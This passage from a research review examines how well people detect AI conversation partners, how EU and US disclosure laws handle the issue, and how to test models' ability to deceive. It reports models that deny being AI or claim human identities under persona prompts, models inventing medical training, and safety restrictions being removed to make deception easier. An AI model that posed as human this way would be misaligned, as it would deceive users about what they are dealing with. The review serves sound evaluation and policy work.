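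Even an early warning won't help much if people look for the wrong things. Participants in the three-person chats seem to have distrusted quick replies, but these did not distinguish the AIs from the humans. Lie detection seems to have a similar limit. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* summarises studies in which experience, such as police work, did not significantly improve accuracy, while structured methods could raise it to around 70%. Some of those methods rely on strategic interviewing, which requires a one-to-one conversation. If the same holds for detecting AI, a warning that explains what to ask should work better than a bare notice, and should be easier to act on in a private chat than in a busy group.

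Judging from the existing data, telling people about AI may mainly change their bias. Only the players of "Human or Not?" were asked to look for bots from the start, yet they were about as sensitive as the judges in the test of local knowledge, though their bias was the opposite. The widespread suspicion in the human-only threads that Chakraborty and colleagues ran could also reflect a shift in bias, but they had no unwarned group for comparison.

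### The main results side by side

The table below gives the main results on the common d′ scale. For yes-or-no questions, the score shows the share of AIs that people called AIs, followed by the share of humans they called AIs. The two shares would be equal if people were guessing. For other questions, the score is the share of correct choices.

| Study | Structure | What people knew | Model and prompt | Chance level | Score | Approximate d′ |
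|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues | One partner | AI possible | Various, personas | Equal shares | 60%, 27% | 0.87 |
| Jones and Bergen's two-party test | One witness | AI possible | GPT-4, persona | Equal shares | 46%, 33% | 0.34 |
| The same | One witness | AI possible | ELIZA | Equal shares | 78%, 33% | 1.21 |
| Jones and Bergen | Two witnesses, separate chats | Exactly one AI | GPT-4.5, persona | 50% | 27% | −0.87 |
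| The same | Two witnesses, separate chats | Exactly one AI | GPT-4.5, minimal | 50% | 64% | 0.51 |
| The same | Two witnesses, separate chats | Exactly one AI | GPT-4o, minimal | 50% | 79% | 1.14 |
| The same | Two witnesses, separate chats | Exactly one AI | ELIZA | 50% | 77% | 1.04 |
| Gressel and colleagues | Two partners, separate chats | Nothing until afterwards | Mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, persona | 50% | 91% | 1.9 |
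| Yan and colleagues | Group of three | Nothing until afterwards | Unnamed model, persona | Equal shares | 32%, 28% | 0.12 |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Thread of about 24 people | AI possible | Unnamed model, with and without personas | Equal shares of threads | 65%, 61% | 0.12 |
| *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* | Group of four | Number of AIs unknown | Four small open models, personas | Equal shares | 75%, 34% | 1.1 |
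| Eckhaus and colleagues | Group of about eight | Exactly one AI | Llama 3.1 8B, casual style | 15% | 60% | 1.5 |

The figures for groups are the roughest because group members influence one another. Students in the threads judged whole discussions rather than individuals, and the Turing Hotel shares depend on how one interprets the published accuracy figure.

A negative d′ corresponds to a win rate above 50%, which means judges responded to a real difference between the AI and humans but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every answer. Reversing answers would not have helped judges who faced an AI with a d′ near zero. Averaging can hide this distinction because d′ values of 0.87 and −0.87 average to zero, even though judges responded to a real difference in both cases.

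### Why the table can't show that groups are harder

The lowest value in the table comes from a three-party test, not from a group. The group results range from 0.12 to 1.5 and overlap with those from one-to-one conversations.

Within a single design, the choice of model and prompt makes just as much difference. In the three-party test, d′ ranges from 1.14 for GPT-4o to −0.87 for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, a gap of about 2.0. Changing only GPT-4.5's prompt shifts d′ by 1.4, the same as the difference between the unwarned three-person groups and the Mafia players.

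The two Turing test designs give similar results for the same machine. Among the Prolific workers Jones and Bergen recruited, the d′ for ELIZA was 1.21 with one witness. With two witnesses, it was 0.85 in five-minute games and 1.36 in fifteen-minute games.

What people knew beforehand doesn't explain the differences between the results either. Gressel and colleagues' participants had been told that both partners were human, yet they later chose correctly 91% of the time. They had a week of messages to think back on, while participants in the three-person groups had ten minutes.

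Results also depend on who the judges are. Llama 3.1 with the persona prompt had a d′ of about 0.2 among Jones and Bergen's undergraduates and −0.5 among their Prolific workers, although the two tests were otherwise nearly identical. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift quickly as people revise their ideas of how machines write, so repeating the same test a year later might give a different score.

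The three-person groups and the Mafia games differ in several of these ways at once. Besides knowing about the AI, the Mafia players were already looking for liars, and they often played again after learning which player had been the AI. They could read one another's suspicions, and the AI they faced was a small model whose messages were more than twice as long as theirs. Participants in the three-person groups took part once and got no feedback. Nearly all of these differences would have helped the Mafia players notice the AI, so the warning could account for most of the gap in detection or very little of it.

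The studies also differ in pay, conversation length and when participants gave their verdict. Rahimov and colleagues paid for correct answers, while Jones and Bergen did not. Conversations lasted from two minutes to a week. In the Turing Game, players could accuse someone as soon as they felt sure. Most other participants gave their verdict at the end, and those who could not reread the chat had to rely on memory.

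### What the evidence supports

The best-established effect of the number of participants follows from arithmetic: if sensitivity stays the same, people will pick out an AI less often from seven candidates than from two. There is also good evidence that mentioning AI makes people more suspicious of a message, because Zhu and Molnar assigned the information at random. In the debate games, individual cases show that one person's discovery can alert another, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

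A second witness plausibly helps a judge who has enough time for both. The Bletchley Park results and those from Rahimov and colleagues suggest this, but the Bletchley Park results could be due to chance and the others have other explanations. It is also plausible that an early warning raises sensitivity by prompting people to ask better questions, and that a shared task lowers it by taking up their attention.

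It is not yet known whether the same AI is harder to notice in a group than in a private chat. A group has both advantages and drawbacks for noticing an AI, and which matter more could depend on whether people have been warned. Members of a warned group can pool what they notice, which an unwarned group may never do.

An experiment could settle much of this by having some people talk in pairs and others in groups, each with and without a warning. Every condition would need human partners so that researchers could measure false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ of 0.4, researchers would need roughly 340 judgments of AIs and 340 of humans in each condition, or somewhat more because group members influence one another. In groups of two people and one AI, each person judges one human and one AI, so the experiment would need about 340 people with a warning and 340 without.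 For comparison, Yan and colleagues analysed data from 786 people. The one-to-one conditions would need twice as many people as the group conditions, because each person judges only one partner.

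## What this means for disclosure requirements

Legislators have had to decide when an AI must identify itself, but they lacked reliable evidence of how often people would notice it without being told. Some laws require a notice unless it is obvious that the speaker is an AI, while others require one only if the AI would mislead a reasonable person. The rest depend on the operator's intentions, whether somebody asks, or how long the conversation lasts. The table sorts the main laws in force in early December 2026 by what triggers the duty to disclose.

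| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must disclose | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | The provider of the system | Nearly everywhere |
| California's SB 243 | The chatbot would mislead a reasonable person | The operator of the platform | Companion chatbots |
| Maine's chatbot law | The chatbot may mislead a reasonable consumer | Whoever uses it to trade | Trade and commerce |
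| California's 2019 bot law | The user of the bot intends to deceive | The user of the bot | Sales and elections |
| Utah's disclosure law | A consumer clearly asks | The supplier | Consumer transactions |
| New York's companion law | An interaction starts, or has lasted three hours | The operator | AI companions |

### Exceptions for an obvious AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The duty does not apply if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Authorities may also use undisclosed AI systems to investigate crimes where the law authorises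 it.

The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI took effect on 2 August 2026. *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported the next day that the new rules were enforceable. An amendment called the AI Omnibus gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It did not postpone the duty to tell people, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission's web page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), still gave 2 August as the starting date as of its last update on 5 November. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

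The exception could leave the disclosure rule with little effect if providers were free to assume that people can tell when they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission says that people who know AI systems exist don't necessarily recognise them in an interaction. It therefore rejects the case a provider might argue, that any sensible person would expect a chatbot because most people know they exist. Zhu and Molnar's email experiment supports the Commission's view.

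The guidelines, which are not binding, limit the exception to cases where an average person would have almost no doubt. By that standard, the words of a conversation alone hardly ever make an AI obvious. Even interrogators who were looking for a machine judged ELIZA to be human in 22% of two-party games, and ELIZA is so simple that the Act might not count it as an AI system. The setting makes the AI obvious in the Commission's examples, which include a code-review tool available only to professional developers and a character in a single-player video game.

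Providers who rely on the exception must be able to show that it applies, but a badly designed study could make almost any agent look obvious. Barrington and colleagues told participants about the AI before asking when they had recognised it, and the judges in Gao and colleagues' study mistook many humans for AIs. Regulators should therefore ask how often participants mistook human partners for AIs, and for evidence that people recognised the AI before anyone raised the subject.

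Researchers can still run experiments like these because the guidelines exempt systems that researchers develop and use solely for science. One example in the guidelines is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation. Research ethics standards still apply, so the exemption would not have settled the complaint about the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

### Would a reasonable person be fooled?

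The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) regulates companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI and repeat the notice at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

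Maine's law applies to trade and commerce. Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), a business must notify consumers if its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing that it is human. "May" sets a lower bar than California's "would". A business whose chatbot fools one person in five might have to disclose it under Maine's law but not California's, although courts do not decide what is reasonable by the share of people fooled.

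Both tests should lead to disclosure for fluent agents with persona prompts. Yan and colleagues' participants called their AI teammates human in 52% of judgments, even after a question had raised the possibility of an AI. The European rule differs from California's and Maine's mainly in doubtful cases. A European provider who is unsure has to disclose, while an operator in either state can argue that no notice was due.

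Many cases are likely to be doubtful because whether people notice an AI depends on the prompt and the audience as well as the model. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and Llama 3.1 did much better with Prolific workers than with undergraduates. An operator who changes a chatbot's instructions or offers it to a different audience would have to reconsider whether disclosure is required.

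Hindsight makes the test even harder to apply. A judge or juror reads the transcript already knowing that the chatbot was an AI, so every repeated phrase looks like a giveaway. A court could avoid this by asking people to judge a mixture of human and AI transcripts without telling them which are which.

The law firm Verrill (2025) suggests that businesses in Maine may find it easier and less risky to always disclose than to judge whether a reasonable consumer would be misled. Limiting the requirement to misleading cases then makes little difference to cautious companies, and mostly benefits those willing to argue that no reasonable consumer would be misled.

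California extended this approach in September 2026. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) summarises a law that will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to disclose their customer service chatbots. The duty applies if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), and the law also forbids these businesses from presenting such chatbots as human. A second law, signed on 10 September according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), amends the section of the code that contains SB 243's trigger. Frankfurt Kurnit report that this law bars companion chatbots used by children from claiming to be human. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date.

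A court can enforce a ban on chatbots claiming to be human by reading what the chatbot wrote, without determining what the user noticed. But such a ban doesn't help a user who never asks and assumes that the friendly chatbot is a person.

### Intent to deceive

California's 2019 bot law requires no judgment about the audience. As CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) summarises it, the law forbids people to use a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the person also intends to deceive the other about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. A person who discloses the bot is not liable.

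The first condition may be easier to prove now than in 2019, because operators of language models write their intentions down in prompts. Yan and colleagues instructed their agents to laugh off questions about whether they were AIs, and the same instruction in a company's prompt would be strong evidence of intent to mislead. The other conditions exclude much of what the earlier sections describe. An agent that poses as a satisfied customer but describes the product accurately may not deceive anyone about the content. The Zurich accounts invented personal histories to change people's opinions, but they sold nothing, and most of their arguments were unrelated to an election.

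The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that legislators in 2018 were mainly worried about deception in business and politics, and that generative AI has since caused bots to multiply. AB 410 would have updated the 2019 rule, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. The rule remains in force, and CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) lists it among existing law.

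### Answering when someone asks

The Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generally requires suppliers to disclose an AI only if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Licensed professionals, such as doctors, must disclose it at the start if the AI collects sensitive data or gives advice that could affect an important decision. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation. A 2025 amendment moved the act's automatic repeal to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

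A duty to answer helps only people who already suspect an AI and are willing to ask. Two earlier results suggest that this may be a small group. In Zhu and Molnar's study, readers who had heard nothing about AI put the probability that an AI wrote the email at 6% at most. In Jones and Bergen's three-party test, interrogators directly asked a witness whether it was human in 19% of games. If 6% of customers became suspicious and 19% of those asked, only about 1% would receive the disclosure. The two figures come from different situations, so this is only an illustration. Ordinary customers might ask even less often than the interrogators, who knew that one witness was an AI and had no reason to be polite.

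People who do ask may not ask clearly enough. One participant in the romance-baiting experiment asked whether the partner was using AI to write his caring messages. A lawyer could argue that this asked about a person's writing aids, not whether there was a person at all. Someone who types "lol are you a bot" may be joking. The rule would protect more people if any sincere doubt counted, which is close to what the European Commission recommends. Its guidelines require a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the conversation suggests that the person is confused.

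The duty to answer is still a useful addition to a notice at the start, because it makes a flat denial illegal. Without such a rule, asking achieves little, as Gressel and colleagues found with their scam agent's instructions. Utah also encourages suppliers to go beyond the minimum by protecting them from enforcement if their AI identifies itself clearly at the outset and throughout the interaction.

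### Repeated reminders

New York's law on AI companions requires a notice at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025). The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025).

Unlike the other rules, this one is mostly for people who already know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the legislator Alex Bores says that such people can still begin to treat the AI like a human and grow attached to it. The reminder is meant to interrupt this. Detection studies can't show whether it works, because they measure what people believe about their partner rather than how they feel about it.

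For people who don't know they are talking to an AI, the rule's opening notice matters far more than its three-hour reminders. Participants in the romance-baiting experiment agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, or an hour and three-quarters over the week. At that pace, nobody would have reached a three-hour reminder, but everyone would have seen an opening notice each day.

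### A group chat with a late joiner

Most of these rules are written for a single user, so they may not make clear who has to tell whom about an AI in a group conversation. Suppose that five friends are planning a holiday in a group chat, and an AI agent called Sam takes part on behalf of a travel company. If a sixth friend joins the next day, it may be unclear who has to tell them that Sam is an AI.

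Under the European rule, Sam's provider must ensure that each of the six friends is told Sam is an AI. The European Commission explains that "first interaction" means each new person's first interaction with the system, so a notice on the first day doesn't cover the friend who joins on the second. The guidelines also require agents to disclose whom they act for, so Sam would have to name the travel company.

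In Maine, the company would have to tell the friends that Sam is an AI if Sam might mislead a reasonable consumer. In Utah, it would have to tell only a friend who asked. Other friends could see the answer in the chat, though the one who joined late might never see it. California's 2019 law would apply only if the company also meant to deceive the friends about the content in order to make a sale. The two laws on companion chatbots would probably not apply.

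If one of the friends had added Sam as a personal assistant with nothing to sell, only the European rule would clearly require disclosure. It would require the provider to design the assistant to identify itself to everyone in the chat. A friend who used Sam for purely private purposes would have no duty under the Act as a user. But a friend who built Sam from a freely available model might count as its provider, and the exemption for private use doesn't cover providers.

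The European rule puts the duty on the provider, but the messaging app controls much of what people see. Only the app can put a badge next to Sam's name, and if it doesn't offer one, the provider has to put the disclosure in Sam's display name or messages. The app also might not tell Sam when somebody joins. Platforms that only pass on other people's AI content have no duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages them to keep any labels on it.

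The friends could learn about Sam in at least three ways.

| Design | The first five friends | The late joiner | Someone who receives a copied message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice at the start | See it once | Misses it without scrolling back | Does not see it |
| Label beside the account name | See it whenever Sam writes | Sees it | Sees it only if the name comes along |
| Label inside every message | See it whenever Sam writes | Sees it | Sees it unless someone deleted it |

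In a busy chat, a notice at the start soon scrolls out of view. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, each agent sent about twelve messages in ten minutes. A label beside the name stays visible, and people who join late can see it too, provided that they don't have to open Sam's profile to find it. A label inside every message goes further, but at the rate those agents posted, it would appear about 72 times an hour. The Commission warns that people stop noticing notices that appear too often ("banner blindness").

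In a group chat, it is probably best to combine a permanent label beside the AI's name with a short notice to each person who joins. Labels inside messages make more sense on a public forum, where people often read a single comment and then leave. The Zurich accounts mostly wrote one comment per thread, so the only obvious place for a notice at the start of a conversation would have been the comment itself.

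Whatever its form, the label has to show which participant is the AI. If a notice said only that one participant was an AI, each of the first five friends would have a 20% chance of guessing which of the other five it was. After the sixth friend joined, the chance would fall to 17%. A notice that an AI might be present is even less helpful, and may have contributed to the widespread suspicion in Chakraborty and colleagues' human-only threads. The Commission also says that a general statement that a website uses AI is not enough. If the AI's account is labeled, people don't have to identify it by its writing style.

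### What disclosure costs

Companies have a commercial reason to prefer weak disclosure triggers. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a voice bot or a human worker. A bot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

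Some of the customers who hung up may have rejected a useful offer out of prejudice, since the bot was as good at the job as a skilled worker. But the result also shows that customers care a great deal about whether a bot is calling them, so a seller who hides it withholds information that would have changed their decision. The drop may be larger or smaller with modern agents, because attitudes may have softened since 2019 and the calls followed a tight script.

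The loss was smaller when the bot identified itself later. This gives sellers a reason to delay the notice until the customer is interested or has already decided. The EU rule prevents this by requiring the notice no later than the first interaction. Utah's general rule does not, because a supplier doesn't have to disclose the bot at any point in the call unless someone asks.

People also place less trust in someone who discloses using AI than in someone who doesn't, as Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma*. Zhu and Molnar found a similar penalty for AI-written emails. Neither study involved an AI conversation partner, and Article 50's duty to announce an AI doesn't cover a person who reviews and sends a message that an AI drafted. But both suggest why voluntary disclosure is unlikely to work. If people rarely notice undisclosed AI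 and judge disclosed AI more harshly, anyone who discloses it is at a disadvantage.

A label can have these effects only if people see it, and there is little evidence about how often they do in a chat. Customers saying in a survey that they saw a label is weak evidence that they did, because nearly 30% of the people shown no label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* remembered one. Inspectors should look at the screen that customers see, and researchers should compare the answers of people who were shown a label with the answers of people who weren't.

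### Operators who ignore the rules

The most common objection to disclosure laws is that the worst offenders will not comply. A romance scammer will not add a label, and nobody has identified the operator of the fox8 botnet. Someone who builds an agent from a downloadable model can also leave out any disclosure that a commercial provider would have built in. Article 50 applies to finished systems and does not explicitly cover the general-purpose models behind them, although the European Commission encourages the developers of those models to add transparency measures.

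Disclosure laws can still change the behaviour of companies that the authorities can find and that have something to lose. Suppose an undisclosed sales bot earns a company $10 per call on average, and disclosure would reduce this to $2. Hiding the bot is then worth $8 per call. If the fine for each undisclosed call were $2,500, Utah's maximum for one violation, disclosure would become more profitable once the authorities fined more than about one in 310 of these calls. They could reach that rate even if no customer noticed the bot, by making test calls, inspecting prompts or following up reports from employees.

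Complaints are a weak basis for enforcing disclosure. The EU allows anyone affected to complain to the authorities, but people who don't notice an AI won't know to complain. Where AI accounts are rare, most complaints will mistake a person for an AI. A regulator can use complaints to decide where to investigate, but needs the operator's records to confirm whether an AI was involved.

### What a missing label means

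Labels could also make undisclosed agents more convincing, because people may assume that an unlabeled account is human. Similarly, in *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that attaching warnings to some false news headlines made readers more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning.

Some of this extra trust would be justified. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 accounts are AIs, so a randomly chosen account has a 10% chance of being one.

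| AI accounts with a label | AI accounts without a label | Chance that an unlabelled account is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 90 of 990 | 9.1% |
| 90 | 10 of 910 | 1.1% |

If 90 of 100 AIs have labels, readers are right to trust unlabelled accounts more than before, because far fewer of them are AIs, though the ten without labels may be the most harmful. If only ten have labels, an unlabelled account is almost as likely to be an AI as before, and readers who become less wary because they see some labels are worse off. The danger is greatest when few operators comply but readers think most do. A platform could reduce this danger by publishing how many unlabelled AI accounts it finds and explaining that a missing label doesn't prove an account is human.

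### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Another approach, which doesn't rely on AI operators being honest, is to have people prove that they are human. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes one version. An issuer, such as a government, first checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single digital credential. When they open an account on a website, their device produces a cryptographic proof that they hold a valid credential. The website learns that the account holder has a credential, but not who they are. Each person has a different pseudonym on each site, so websites can't track people by combining records.

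The main advantage of limiting each person to one account per site is that one person can't open a thousand. Under that limit, the operator of fox8 would have needed 1,140 people or their credentials, and the Zurich researchers would have needed 13. The limit would not depend on anyone noticing or reporting the AI.

The system has drawbacks even if the cryptography works perfectly. The issuer has to check people's identity, perhaps with official documents or a biometric scan, and may become a target for thieves or a tool for a government that wants to exclude critics. People without documents could lose access to ordinary websites. Those who need anonymity, such as someone describing abuse on a forum, might not trust a promise that nobody can trace them. A site could limit these problems by making the credential optional and marking the accounts that have one, but unmarked accounts would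 then come under suspicion, including those of people with good reasons not to apply.

A credential also proves only that a person controls an account, not that the person writes the messages. In the holiday chat, one of the friends could connect an AI agent to their verified account, and the rest would see a verified-human mark beside every message the agent sent. Some people might also sell or rent out their credentials. Proof of personhood would therefore work best against large networks of fake accounts, and a single undisclosed agent would still need a label. The European Commission suggests using similar technology to label agents too, with digital wallets that hold a verifiable record of an AI agent's identity and permissions.

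## What this means for tests of models' ability to deceive

Disclosure rules can't stop an operator who is willing to break them. The harm such an operator can do depends partly on how well the model passes as a person, and developers and governments can test that before the model is released. A Turing test is the obvious method. Jones and Bergen describe theirs as "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people", meaning its ability to make them believe it is a real person.

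A Turing test score measures how well a model can create one false belief, that it is human, when instructed to. The score doesn't show whether the model would pose as a human without that instruction. Jones and Bergen note that a language model without any prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI.

The score also doesn't show how well the model can lie about other things. A chatbot labelled as an AI can still mislead customers about a product or hide what it is trying to achieve. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, studied deception about aims by having ten GPT-4o agents play the party game Mafia, two of them secretly as the mafia. GPT-4-Turbo then read transcripts of 35 such games, with the roles removed, and named two players as the mafia. It did the same for 28 games between people. It got at least one name right in 52% of attempts on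 the AI games, compared with about 38% expected from guessing, and in 59% on the human games, compared with about 40%.

Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in such games. But the six-point gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37), even if all 198 attempts were independent. They weren't, because they come from only 63 games, which GPT-4-Turbo read at several stages. The AI players also averaged 110 words per message, compared with 6 for the people, so the transcripts differed in much more than skill at lying. No person tried to catch the AI players, so the experiment can't show whether they would have fooled people.

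### Whether a model admits to being an AI

Researchers can measure a model's tendency to pose as human by asking it what it is. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) did this with six text models in *Disclosure By Design*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The team asked each model 20 versions of a direct question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions to a model. They repeated each combination ten times, producing 7,000 answers per model.

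| Instructions in the system prompt | Answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models |
| Be a 20-year-old woman called Jane | Under 50% for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Lower still |
| Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The instruction to be Jane doesn't mention AI or lying, so the answers in that row come closest to showing the models' own tendency. The last row mainly measures obedience. The models disclosed less than 25% of the time even when an instruction to always disclose came before a prompt that forbade disclosure.

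Gausen and colleagues count both evasive answers and outright claims to be human as failures to disclose. That suits a disclosure rule, because both leave the user uninformed. A test of deception should report them separately, because a model that answers "that's kinda deep for me" has dodged the question, while one that answers "I'm Marcus—just a regular guy" has given a false answer.

A model can also imply that it is human when nobody has asked whether it is. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) covers 19,200 responses from sixteen models with downloadable weights. When asked how they had acquired their knowledge, some models playing a doctor described going to medical school and training in surgical residencies. A model that disclosed it was an AI in one professional role did not always do so in another. Models playing a neurosurgeon disclosed that they were AIs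 much more often when given an instruction about describing themselves truthfully than when given a general instruction to be honest.

Researchers usually write the questions for such tests themselves, but ordinary people ask differently. For *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read the last part of an invented conversation and wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Another 18% were personal questions such as "Are you married?", 11% requested something that an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3% tried to exploit a known weakness of AI systems. The remaining 37% didn't explicitly probe the partner's identity, in some cases because the person had misunderstood the task. People were less direct in the dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match.

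*RealityTest* bases its main results on direct questions alone and treats disclosure in response to them as the minimum standard of transparency. The 17 text models were given a role to play but no instructions about disclosure, and they said they were AIs between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%). If only direct questions led to disclosure, even the most open model would tell only about 28% of the people who tried to find out (the 31% who asked directly × 92%), and the least open about 2%.

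A model's tendency to hide that it is an AI can differ from its ability to do so. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in answer to only 13% of the direct questions in *RealityTest*, yet interrogators in the three-party test caught it in 79% of games. GPT-5.1 disclosed in 86% of cases, while its predecessor, GPT-5, beat real people in 59% of the fifteen-minute games when given a persona prompt. The prompts and settings differed, so the comparison is loose, but a tester who measured only tendency or only ability could easily misjudge which model is riskier.

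Neither of these tests from the UK institute had the model talk to a live person. A program supplied the question, and another model graded the answer (GPT-4o for *Disclosure By Design* and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for *RealityTest*). The graders agreed well with people who checked samples, but they classified only what the model wrote, and a person may well disbelieve a model that claims to be called Marcus. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), from Google DeepMind, human judges tried to tell whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a choice. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75%. However, they read finished texts and knew that they were looking for an AI.

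A deception test set in a group chat would need an extra category of answer for silence. If someone asks "Is anyone here a bot?", an agent can say nothing and let the conversation move on. That would be conspicuous in a one-to-one chat, but nobody expects everyone in a group to reply.

### How an impersonation score can mislead

A test of a model's ability to deceive should show what a determined operator could get the model to do, so it needs a strong prompt. Jones and Bergen found that GPT-4.5 passed as human about twice as often with a persona prompt as with a minimal one. If they had tested only the minimal prompt, they would have reported that people usually identify GPT-4.5 as an AI.

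Safety training can also hide a model's ability to deceive, which matters because a scammer would choose a model that doesn't refuse questions. In October 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study with 1,916 human judges that included a small live test. According to SecurityLab's *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (2026), judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app and were right in all ten conversations, partly because the model sometimes refused questions in a characteristic way. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions switched off, the judges were no longer always right. Llama is also a stronger model, so the refusals may not explain the whole change.

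Trying several prompts and reporting only the best result overstates a model's ability to deceive. Suppose five prompts each have a true win rate of 50%, and a tester tries each in 30 games. By chance, the best of the five will win about 61% of its games on average. The tester should therefore choose the best prompt in one set of games and measure its win rate in another, as Jones and Bergen did.

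A two-party score should also be compared with the result for real people. In an earlier test that Wellyanto and colleagues cite, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games and real people did in 66%, which gives a d′ of about 0.42. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study, people who read chats recognised only 47% of the machine's replies, but they also mistook 34% of the human replies for a machine's, which gives a d′ of 0.34.

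A test with one interrogator who has been warned about the AI measures a model's ability to deceive in only one setting. A model that does well when it must answer each message in turn can still write too much in a group, as the agents in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* did. Conversely, a model that a suspicious interrogator catches in five minutes may go unnoticed for months among people who have no reason to question it. A developer who wants to know about scams or forum accounts therefore needs other tests as well.

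### Can AI judges replace people?

Human judges are slow and expensive, and a developer may want to test dozens of prompts on every new model. AI judges would make that easy, but their accuracy depends heavily on which model does the judging. On the 557 pairs of transcripts in the Inverse Turing Bench, Hager and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.6, two models from the same developer. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63% of the time without reasoning and 58% with the maximum amount.

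The test format also affects accuracy. GPTZero was right 89% of the time when it chose between two transcripts and 77% of the time when it classified them one by one. An unbiased judge with 77% accuracy on single transcripts should reach about 86% when choosing between two, so most of the difference comes from the change in format.

The most accurate AI judge is not necessarily the best substitute for people. Accuracy matters for finding AI accounts, but the purpose of a deception test is to predict what people will believe. A judge that notices things people miss will make a model look less able to deceive people than it is. In the benchmark, witnesses with a persona prompt won 60% of their games against live interrogators. They would have won only 41% if Opus 4.6 had been the judge, and the tester might have concluded that they couldn't pass.

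AI judges can also fail to recognize an AI. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reported in October that seven chatbots had identified just three AI participants in 98 tests. The original paper appears to be *When machines judge humanness*, which also describes seven AI judges and three correct identifications. It covers 238 tests, so the other 140 probably had human participants. The judges included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions of its own.

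The judges could have caught only 3 out of 98 because they habitually answered "human". But their ratings suggest that they also noticed a difference between AI participants and real people and misread it, as people did with GPT-4.5. On average, they gave AI participants a 0.88 probability of being human and real people only 0.78. Their choice of questions may have contributed to the error. The most common subjects were emotions (14%), memory (13%) and behaviour (11%), and a language model can easily write a convincing answer about its feelings. The judges were models from the first half of 2025, and Hager and colleagues' results suggest that some newer models would do better, at least as readers.

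AI judges have also performed poorly on speech. In *Human or Machine?*, nine models averaged 45% accuracy on spoken dialogues that people classified correctly 73% of the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Several models labeled most dialogues human, while one had a strong bias toward labeling them machine.

An AI judge and a person may get the same score after seeing different evidence. The AI judge in *Detecting AI Impostors* received the complete transcript of a match, including accusations and denials that the pupils had not seen when they first voted.

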